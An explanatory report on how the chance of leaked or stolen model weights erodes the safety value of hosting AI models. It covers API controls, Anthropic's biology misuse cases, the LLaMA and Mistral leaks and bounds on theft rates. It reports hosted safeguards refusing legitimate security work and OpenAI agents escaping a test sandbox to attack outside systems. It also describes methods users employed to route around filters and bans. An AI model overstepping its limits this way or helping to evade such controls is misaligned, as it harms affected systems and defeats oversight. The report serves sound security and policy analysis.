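# How the risk of leaked or stolen weights reduces the safety value of hosting AI models

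## What a company controls when it hosts a model, and what ends when the weights escape

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these numbers little by little until the model gives useful answers, so the finished file holds nearly everything that the training achieved. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

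A company can host a model it has trained, keeping the weights on servers it owns or rents while users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 work this way. Or the company can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Between these two options, some hosts let customers train a model further on their own examples without giving them the weights, and some publishers attach licences that restrict what downloaders may do.

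The download is the important step for safety because nobody can undo it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can delete a model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But deleting the model doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

Companies host models partly for commercial reasons, since it is hard to charge for a file that anyone can copy. The safety argument for hosting is that the company can monitor how people use a model and stop misuse. This argument is strongest for biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Many of those safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy of the weights would run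 without them. The safety value of hosting therefore depends partly on how well the developer secures the weights.

### What a host can do

API controls are measures a host can apply to its users and to the model they use. Each requires the host to have something in place.

A company that hosts a model can check who uses it. Anthropic asks some Claude users for an identity document and a selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds. According to Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's systems can require this check when an account shows signs of reselling access or of operating from a country Anthropic does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. Users who fail the check lose their accounts.

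For sensitive biology, the checks apply to institutions rather than individuals. Organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* have to describe themselves and the work they propose. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after reviewing their governance, biosafety and security. OpenAI provides GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, only to eligible organisations (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The criteria include work on human health, legitimate research and strong security (*OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, Axios, 2026). These restrictions work only if every user has to pass the checks and credentials are hard to fake or lend.

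Filters check the text that goes into and comes out of the model. A filter is typically a classifier, a smaller model that the developer has trained to recognise dangerous material, such as help with making a virus more harmful. When the classifier flags a request or an answer, the host blocks it. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although filters use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

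A filter also judges text with little knowledge of who sent it or why, so hosting can block legitimate work. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's security team asked hosted models to analyze the attack logs, the safeguards refused the requests because the logs were full of the attacker's malicious commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the refusal to the host's inability to verify where the logs came from. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops its own scheme for controlling access to models and data.

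Monitoring connects one user's activity across many conversations, which matters because people who want forbidden help often split the job into pieces that look innocent on their own. Anthropic described an Iranian spyware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten, but the safeguards did worse once the developer split the work across smaller sessions. To catch this, a host needs stored records and people to read them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators review suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned with governments and other companies. Some customers, however, use Claude under zero data retention, where the host keeps no record of the content, so investigators have much less to work with.

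A host bans accounts based on what its other checks find. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse found by its automated safeguards and investigators. A banned user can register again under another name, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the host can link the new account to the old one.

A host can also repair a model after release. Attackers keep finding new ways to make models misbehave, and the host can respond by changing the model or its filters for every user at once. A company that has published the weights cannot update every copy. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to drop its restrictions and produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported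 that Mindgard had alerted Moonshot and received no reply. Moonshot could repair the version on its own servers, but not the copies people had downloaded.

Finally, a host can stop serving a model altogether, which also gives governments a way to intervene. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand corrective measures from both hosts and publishers, but as OpenMined points out, only a host can restrict or end access afterwards.

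### Biology research on Claude in 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company described five cases without naming the institutions or countries, and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Much of the work could have been used to develop vaccines or drugs as well as weapons.

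One case involved nearly every control. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, which proposed gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Gain-of-function research alters an organism genetically to give it new or stronger properties. The filter had stopped every related exchange, but the combination of this research and a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate. Its investigators found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through US infrastructure to get around the regional block and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Its developers had also set it up to send any request Claude refused to a competitor's model.

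Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Within weeks the developers were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities, and their customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. The operator also used Claude to write much of the code that sent biology prompts to more permissive models, describing the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya project continued too, and Claude helped edit its research outputs, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

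In another case, a researcher outside the US sent Claude thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which had weaker safeguards, and switched to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. The filters kept the researcher from using the stronger models for this work but did not stop it.

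The filters were less effective in the remaining cases. A reseller's customer, one of more than a dozen behind a single account, used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. The filters also did little to stop two other researchers, one building a catalogue of venom peptides and the other redesigning toxins. Anthropic said this was by design. It had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and it said a classifier cannot reliably tell a harmful purpose from a medical one in this kind of research. It concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

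All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases and has an interest in showing that closed models permit oversight. Outsiders cannot check the details. Much of what Anthropic reported is unflattering, which makes its accounts of failures easier to believe than its accounts of successes. The company could not count the misuse it failed to notice, so the cases don't show how often its controls succeed.

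If the same scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no company would have had logs of their use or an account to ban. One of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report comes close to this. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a phone-monitoring platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. It kept running after Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work on Claude.

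### What counts as an escape

The weights of a hosted model escape when the developer loses exclusive control over them through a leak or theft. Anyone can download the weights after a public leak, whereas in a private theft the thief, perhaps a state or a criminal group, keeps the copy to itself. A private theft can later become a public leak if the thief publishes the weights or loses control of them.

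After a public leak, the API controls still work on the official service, but the people they would stop can use a leaked copy instead. Identity checks, classifiers and logs run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to leaked copies. A leaked copy keeps the model's trained habit of refusing, but whoever holds the weights can often remove it. The developer can repair only its own copy. If it withdraws the model, its paying customers lose access while the leaked copies keep running.

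Theft has a narrower effect if the thief keeps the weights private. The thief escapes all of the host's controls, and Bengio and colleagues add that a thief lacks the reputational, legal and commercial reasons a legitimate company has to deploy its model safely. Everyone else still has to go through the host. If a state stole the weights and guarded them well, a lone would-be poisoner with an ordinary Claude account would still face the host's controls.

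Several kinds of abuse resemble an escape but leave the weights on the host's servers. People who open accounts under false names, buy access from a reseller, or use stolen credentials still send every request to those servers. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, criminals used a stolen API key, the password that gives a customer's software access to the model, for roughly three weeks, but a host can cancel a key. Jailbreaking means writing a prompt that tricks a model into answering what it would normally refuse. This defeats a safeguard, but the host can respond with a fix.

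Distillation is the hardest of these to separate from theft. A developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have done this through fraudulent accounts, using many millions of exchanges. The student belongs to whoever trained it, and the teacher's host has no control over it, but the teacher's weights have not leaked. Distillation therefore affects how soon others have a comparable model, and counting it as an escape as well would count the same loss twice.

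### What hosting is worth

The hosting advantage is the harm that a company prevents by hosting a model instead of publishing its weights. Suppose that publishing a model would lead to ten serious incidents, and that hosting it with leaky filters and week-long bans would lead to four. The hosting advantage is then six incidents. An escape can add at most those six incidents, because the other four would happen anyway.

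Hosting a model may be only slightly safer than releasing its weights, and for some harms people dispute whether it is safer or less safe. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open weights help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and the Hugging Face episode supports their argument. CBS News reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Much of the letter's argument concerns cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders use the same tools.

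The discount is the fraction of the hosting advantage that a company should expect to lose because the weights may escape. It depends on the escape rate, the control window and the surviving share. The escape rate is the chance per year that a model's weights escape, given that they have not already. The control window is the time during which hosting still prevents harm, and it closes when an equally dangerous model is freely available, even if no weights have been stolen. An escape early in the window loses the most hosting advantage, and an escape after the window closes loses none. The surviving share is the fraction of the hosting advantage that remains after an escape. It may be close to zero after a public leak, and much higher after a theft by a state that keeps the weights secret.

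A fourth quantity is how well the API controls work, which determines how much safety hosting adds before the risk of a leak is counted. This varies from user to user, even within Anthropic's five cases. The filters limited the bird flu researcher to old and weak models, so a leaked copy of a stronger one would have helped them. The customer who drafted a poxvirus grant on Opus 5 in an hour already had the model's help, so an escape would have changed almost nothing for that request.

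## Case reports: the LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models online, a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024 someone also posted the weights of an older model from Mistral, a French AI company. These are the best-documented leaks of language models whose developers had restricted access to them. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence about how secure a model is when its weights stay on the developer's own servers. They are better evidence of how quickly people use a leaked model and how little the developer can do about it.

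### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Instead of hosting the models, Meta published the code for running them and gave the weights to approved applicants. It considered academics, industry researchers and people in government and civil society case by case, and those it approved had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said in its announcement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that the purpose was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

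Meta could therefore choose who received the weights, but it had none of a host's controls over what they did next.

On 3 March a link to a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no single server has to hold it. The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model that anyone could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how the company shared its models.

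Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, published an interview transcript in which he explained how he got the LLaMA models. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but among the files that had already arrived, he found the link Meta had sent to the leaker. It still worked, and he downloaded the weights from Meta's own server at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 235 gigabytes, which would take under twenty minutes at that speed. Presser was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour.

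Presser told other people about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for downloads and changing his download script to fetch them from there. He assumed that thousands of people got the models this way.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee. The link in the torrent supports this, because Meta sent such links to approved applicants. It doesn't prove who posted the files, since an applicant could have passed the link to someone else. Presser also expected that Meta could identify the applicant by matching the link against its records. That might have shown Meta who was responsible, but it would not have undone the leak.

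### How quickly people put LLaMA to use

Many people who tried LLaMA at first thought it was bad. Presser found that Meta's sample code used poor settings for choosing each next word, which made the model repeat itself endlessly. He changed the settings and judged the results close to those of GPT-3, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT. He then posted his code, so others could get similar results without specialised knowledge.

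The hardware was not much of an obstacle either. The largest LLaMA model could run on a single A100, a data-centre chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent, whereas Presser said that such models usually needed eight. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A timeline in Finxter's *Google Says "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI* gives the next steps:

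- On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a small and very cheap computer, although too slowly to be practical.
- On 13 March researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained at low cost to follow instructions.
- On 18 March Georgi Gerganov ran LLaMA on the ordinary processor of a MacBook, after shortening each of the model's numbers to four bits.
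- On 19 March another group released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA.

The timeline comes from an internal Google memo that SemiAnalysis published in 2023. Its author wanted to persuade Google that freely available models were catching up with its own, so had reason to stress their speed. The dates are less open to dispute. On 6 March, Presser guessed that someone would turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT within about a year, and within two at most. Alpaca, a rough step in that direction, came out a week later.

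Some of this speed was specific to LLaMA. The models were small enough for hobbyists to run, and Meta had not trained them to refuse requests, so users had no safeguards to remove. A leaked model that needed racks of specialised chips would reach fewer people at first.

The leak also put careful users at a disadvantage. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's trained weights while it discussed them with Meta, but people who ignored the licence could use LLaMA as they liked. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Approved access also led to misuse. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, connected a LLaMA model that he said he had downloaded legitimately to the chat service Discord, where users got it to produce hate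 speech.

In June 2023 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the risk of spam, fraud and malware. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), which announced the letter, Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but Meta was sending complete copies to many people, and any one of them could share the files.

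On 18 July 2023, Meta published Llama 2, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, for anyone to download. The LLaMA leak had therefore made a model of this class freely available about four and a half months early, and Meta's restrictions could have prevented harm only during those months.

### Why the takedowns failed

Starting on 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA, and Hugging Face complied. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero wrote that Meta considered one copy an unauthorised distribution, and asked Meta and the uploader to respond publicly.

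On 20 March, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for llama-dl, Presser's project, which contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere. The notice (Meta, 2023) claimed that most copies of the project infringed Meta's rights as much as the original did, so GitHub disabled all 403 copies at once.

The user who received the notice then filed a counter-notice, arguing that copyright did not protect the material, as Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reported. US copyright law lets a site restore material after a counter-notice unless the complaining company sues. GitHub restored the project, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, so no court decided whether a company can use copyright to control model weights, which a computer produces by training on other people's text.

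Even a clear legal victory would have had limited reach. Meta could send takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face because those companies respond to legal notices. But thousands of people had the weights on their own machines, and anyone sharing the torrent could supply the files to others. Meta would have had to find all of them to end the distribution. The takedowns may have deterred people with only a passing interest, but they could not stop someone willing to use a torrent.

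### Mistral's leaked model, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The upload included no information about the model's origin, but people soon noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its numbers with fewer digits, which makes the file smaller and lets it run on cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality.

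Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". According to Mensch, the model was an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", and the leaked version was quantised and watermarked. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had a full computing cluster, to start working with a few customers quickly. The main training ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, about four months before the leak. Mensch did not say when the customer received the model, so outsiders cannot tell how long it stayed confidential.

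Although miqu-1-70b was an old model, it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in users' tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. These were informal tests in the first days after the leak, and such tests often favour a model that has caught people's attention. Still, they suggest that the customer's employee leaked a better model than anyone could then download legally.

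A watermark in a model's weights is typically a hidden pattern in the numbers that the owner can later check for to show that a copy came from that model. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the owner can also identify which customer leaked it. Mensch knew that the leak came from a customer's employee. He may have learned this from the watermark, but he did not say so, and he could also have learned it from the customer or from the fact that only a few companies had this version.

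The watermark did not prevent the leak or limit what people did with the model. Users began altering the files almost at once. In the discussion below the upload, *Might consider attribution*, several people wrote that others had converted the model back to a more precise number format, which is easier to train further. Another user pointed out that this doesn't recover the detail lost in quantising. It still gives people a model they can adapt. One user ran the model on a rented server that cost $30 a month and got answers to short prompts in under a minute. Another asked whether quantising the model had removed the watermark. Someone replied that Mistral itself had given partners the quantised version, in which case the leaker had not quantised the model to hide anything. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the watermark survived the later conversions.

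A watermark works mainly as a deterrent, by making a potential leaker expect to be caught. Mistral's watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. The personal download link in the torrent similarly exposed LLaMA's leaker.

Mistral responded far more mildly than Meta had. Mensch commented on the upload that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. Many users praised him for the comment. One user objected that the model was stolen and that people were wrong to demand that Mistral release the original too.

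Mistral had little to protect, because the leaked model was out of date by the company's own standards and Meta had already published the Llama 2 weights it was built on. For the same reasons, the leak probably did little harm to safety. Mistral also depended on the goodwill of developers who used its freely available models. It chose to respond mildly, but a company in the same position with a dangerous model would have had no better way to get it back.

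### Two other leaks

The NovelAI leak is also widely known, although its public record is thinner. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image-generation services. The company acknowledged the break-in, and its image models soon circulated as a torrent. NovelAI had let customers use these models only through its service, so its case is closer than LLaMA's to the theft of a hosted model. But it was a small company, and its image generator was adapted from Stable Diffusion, which was already free to download. Nobody has confirmed a comparable theft of a leading hosted language model.

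In July 2024 a torrent of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, appeared about a day before Meta published the weights itself. It never became clear how the files got out. The leak did Meta almost no harm because the company was about to give up control of the weights anyway.

### The Numbat upload

Around 1 November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user posted what would be a far more serious leak if it were real. In *numbat*, burner22 describes the upload as a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, from Anthropic's next model in the class of Claude Mythos, with about 14 trillion parameters in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. Asked how they got it, burner22 offers no explanation, and asked whether it is real, answers only "yes." Others have challenged it as a fake.

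The main argument that the upload is genuine is its name. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in late March 2026. According to burner22, a comment in that code mentioned the launch of something called "numbat". If so, the name had been public for seven months before the upload, and anyone could have used it. A forum post, *The Claude Code Source Leak*, noted at the time that the source-code leak did not include any weights.

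The other arguments are technical and weaker than they look. The upload's files have the right sizes, and their contents follow the rules of the number format that burner22 says Anthropic used, but meaningless numbers in that format could pass the same checks. The description also includes two commands for verifying the upload. One counts the items in the first file and the other reads the total size from an index, but burner22 supplied both the file and the index.

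Hugging Face automatically lists the model at 6.8 trillion parameters, about half of what burner22 claims, but this is weak evidence against the claim. The format stores each parameter in four bits, or two per byte, so software that counted bytes would report roughly half the true number.

The obvious test is to run the model and see whether it writes like a system of that class. By burner22's own figure, just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, more than most people have access to. Researchers could use less hardware by checking a few files for the statistical patterns that training leaves and random numbers lack. But a careful forger could copy those patterns from a published model, so passing this check would not prove that the weights came from Anthropic.

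The earlier cases did not depend on such tests, because Meta demanded the removal of the LLaMA files as its own property and Mensch said publicly that miqu-1-70b was Mistral's. No developer has confirmed Numbat's origin in this way, and its nearly 6,000 downloads in a month are evidence only of curiosity.

False claims can also hide a real leak. After Anthropic's source code leaked, a post on X on 2 April 2026 claimed that the leak was an April Fools' joke and the code was fake. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found this to be untrue, since an Anthropic spokesperson had acknowledged the error and the company had acted to get the code off GitHub. False reports and false denials both matter when there are so few cases. Someone who believed burner22 would count one leak of a frontier model from its developer's own servers, when the confirmed number is zero.

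### Why distributed weights are a different reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. The table compares the four leaks, though the details are less certain for NovelAI and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Who held the weights | How they got out | Time to escape | Distance from the best model of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models (October 2022) | The company itself | Break-in, then a torrent | Within days of the image service's launch | Strong at anime-style images; built on a free model |
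| LLaMA (March 2023) | Applicants whom Meta approved | Torrent, apparently from an applicant's copy | 7 days after release to applicants | Ahead of GPT-3 on Meta's tests; behind GPT-4, released the same month |
| miqu-1-70b (January 2024) | Mistral's early customers | A customer's employee posted it | About 4 months after training; time with the customer unknown | Behind GPT-4; ahead of most other models in some informal tests |
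| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta and possibly launch partners | Torrent, source unknown | About a day before planned publication | Close to the best hosted models |

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are fairly strong evidence that weights a developer gives to outsiders can get out within days, and that one careless or generous recipient is enough. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *p* of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 recipients who each have a 1% chance of leaking, that is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because real recipients don't act independently and nobody has published how many applicants Meta approved. Even so, the formula implies that better vetting has limited effect when there are many recipients. Halving each recipient's chance of leaking in the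 first example only reduces the total from 63% to 39%.

The cases do not show that every restricted release leaks. Meta said it had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way, and Vice called the LLaMA leak the first of its kind from a major technology company. An estimate of how often restricted releases leak should include those earlier releases, but nobody has a full count of the releases that stayed restricted, because they don't make the news.

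Secret copying is also missing from the record. Both leaks became known because someone posted the weights in public. If the customer's employee had kept miqu-1-70b or sold it to a rival, Mistral might never have found out. The leakers' motives matter too. Mensch attributed the Mistral leak to an excess of enthusiasm, and many of the people who shared LLaMA believed that powerful models should be free to everyone. Someone who thought a model could help a terrorist make a virus might be less willing to post it, and a spy would have no reason to.

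The LLaMA and Mistral leaks give no estimate of how often weights leak when the developer keeps them on its own servers. Meta and Mistral put complete copies on other people's machines, after which their own security hardly mattered. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so they have no weights to post. To get the weights, someone has to break in, as NovelAI's intruders did, or already work for the developer or one of its contractors. The chance that one of LLaMA's applicants would leak the weights is not evidence of how likely intruders or insiders are to do so.

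The line between hosted and distributed models is not always sharp. A developer may run its model on a cloud company's machines or install a copy in a customer's own data centre. Each arrangement adds people who could take the weights, and the LLaMA leak becomes more relevant as the developer gives up more control over the machines. Access to a model can also spread this way without the weights leaking. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but an unauthorised group still gained access, apparently through a contractor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that this was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

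## The record of hosted frontier models: break-ins but no confirmed theft

Nobody has confirmed a theft of the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, from a company that hosts it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. The 2022 break-in at NovelAI is arguably an exception, but NovelAI was not a frontier developer like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models raise the most serious safety concerns.

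Intruders had already got into other systems at leading AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cite Microsoft's email as an example. In 2026 outsiders reached internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who allegedly hid a recorder in a meeting room. Nobody has shown that weights left OpenAI or Anthropic in any of these cases.

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. A Reuters report, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, quotes him as warning that China could wipe out the US lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. He thought a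 theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Alper wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. Khanna's request is useful mainly because it covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. Ten failed attempts and no attempts would both mean zero thefts, but only the failed attempts would be evidence that the companies' defences work.

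### How much a count of zero can show

A count of zero confirmed thefts means little without knowing how many opportunities there were for one. One way to count opportunities is in company-years, where each company adds one for every year it hosts a closed frontier model. Four companies account for most of the record.

| Company | When outsiders could first use a closed model | Years to the end of November 2026 |
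|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2020 (GPT-3) | 6.5 |
| Anthropic | March 2023 (Claude) | 3.7 |
| Google | March 2023 (Bard) | 3.7 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | November 2023 (Grok) | 3.1 |
| Total | | 17.0 |

Counting Meta would add little to the record, because it published the weights of its main models for most of this period. Counting smaller hosts such as Cohere would add several years, but their models are less tempting to thieves, so the record would look more reassuring than it is.

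Suppose that every company has the same chance *p* of losing its weights in a year, and that company-years are independent. The chance of no theft in *n* company-years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and at any higher rate a record without thefts would be even less likely. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

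With 17 company-years, the bound is 3/17, or about 18% a year. Solving the formula exactly gives 16%. If the count stops in December 2025, the date of Bengio and colleagues' finding, there are about 13 company-years and the bound is 23%. These rates are high, since at 18% a year a company would have a 45% chance of losing its weights within three years.

The true rate could be far lower. At a rate of 10% a year, the chance of 17 company-years without a theft would be 17%. At 4% it would be 50%, and at 1% it would be 84%. The record is strong evidence against rates above 20% and mild evidence against 10%, but it is little help in choosing between 4% and 1%.

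People sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession to get a single figure. It treats every annual rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any evidence. After *n* years without a theft, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 5% here. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, so someone who already believed such thefts were rare would get a lower one.

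The assumption of independence is also doubtful because the four companies face many of the same attackers. If the most capable intelligence services had not yet decided to steal weights, all 17 company-years would be free of thefts for the same reason, and they would provide much less evidence than 17 separate trials.

For biological weapons, the relevant record is shorter. It starts in 2025, with the models that led developers to add biological safeguards, because older weights would have been less useful to someone trying to make such a weapon. Counting all four companies from mid-2025 gives fewer than six company-years. The upper bound is then about 41% a year, calculated with the exact formula because the 3/*n* approximation is too rough for such a short record.

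### Thefts that nobody hears about

These figures assume that every theft becomes public. If only a fraction *d* do, public thefts occur at a rate of *p* × *d*. A count of zero then limits only that product, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). With 17 company-years, the bound is 35% if half of all thefts become public and 71% if a quarter do. If fewer than about 18% do, the formula gives more than 100%, so the record sets no limit on *p*.

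*d* depends on who takes the weights. Public leaks, such as those of LLaMA and Mistral's model, are hard to miss, so *d* is close to 1. Criminals who sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it have to tell somebody, but a state that wants the weights for its own use has strong reason to keep the theft secret. The 18% bound is therefore reasonable for public leaks, while the rate of private theft by states could be much higher without outsiders knowing. The surviving share is also larger after a private theft than after a public leak.

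Some thefts stay unknown because the company is slow to notice them. Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, of uploading more than 500 confidential files to his own account over roughly a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023 and questioned him, and he said he didn't intend to leave. He resigned soon afterwards. The public found out when the FBI arrested him in March 2024.

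The files described Google's data centres for training AI, and the charges did not mention weights. The weights of a large model take up far more space than 500 documents, so copying them should be easier to notice. Still, Ding allegedly copied files for months at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. He also drew attention to himself by pitching his own company to investors at a conference in China, which someone working for an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

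A government may also know about a theft that the victim has missed. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' classified information about threats. An intelligence agency could learn of a theft by spying on the thief, then say nothing to protect its source. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models in November with a classified annex, so the public cannot see everything the lawmakers learned.

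The public part of that report contains mild evidence against large-scale theft by Chinese AI companies. The committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models", which seems to mean distillation. Distillation is laborious, and a company that had Claude's weights would have little need for it. The finding isn't evidence against theft by an intelligence service that has not shared the weights with Chinese companies, or theft of an older model that those companies have already matched.

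### Why past years may be a poor guide

Even a complete record of past thefts could understate the current risk, because the weights have become much more valuable to steal. Few spy agencies would have made GPT-3 a priority in 2020. By October 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, was calling the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. OpenAI's first two and a half years as a host came before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. Leaving out those years reduces the record to 14.5 company-years and raises the bound to 21%.

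Attacks are also becoming easier, because AI models can do work that used to require specialists. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are the clearest example. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running routine tests of its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got past the controls and attacked both Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own internal research infrastructure. OpenAI had not intended this, and attributed it to the models' attempts to solve the test. More than 1,000 agents escaped, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in the tests. The agents had advantages that an outside thief would lack, since they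 started on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. But a thief with a similar model would need far fewer skilled people than before, and OpenAI warned that attackers may start using groups of agents in the same way.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. OpenAI had built these models and was testing them for those capabilities. If it still misjudged them, outsiders' older estimates of how hard it is to break into an AI company are probably out of date too.

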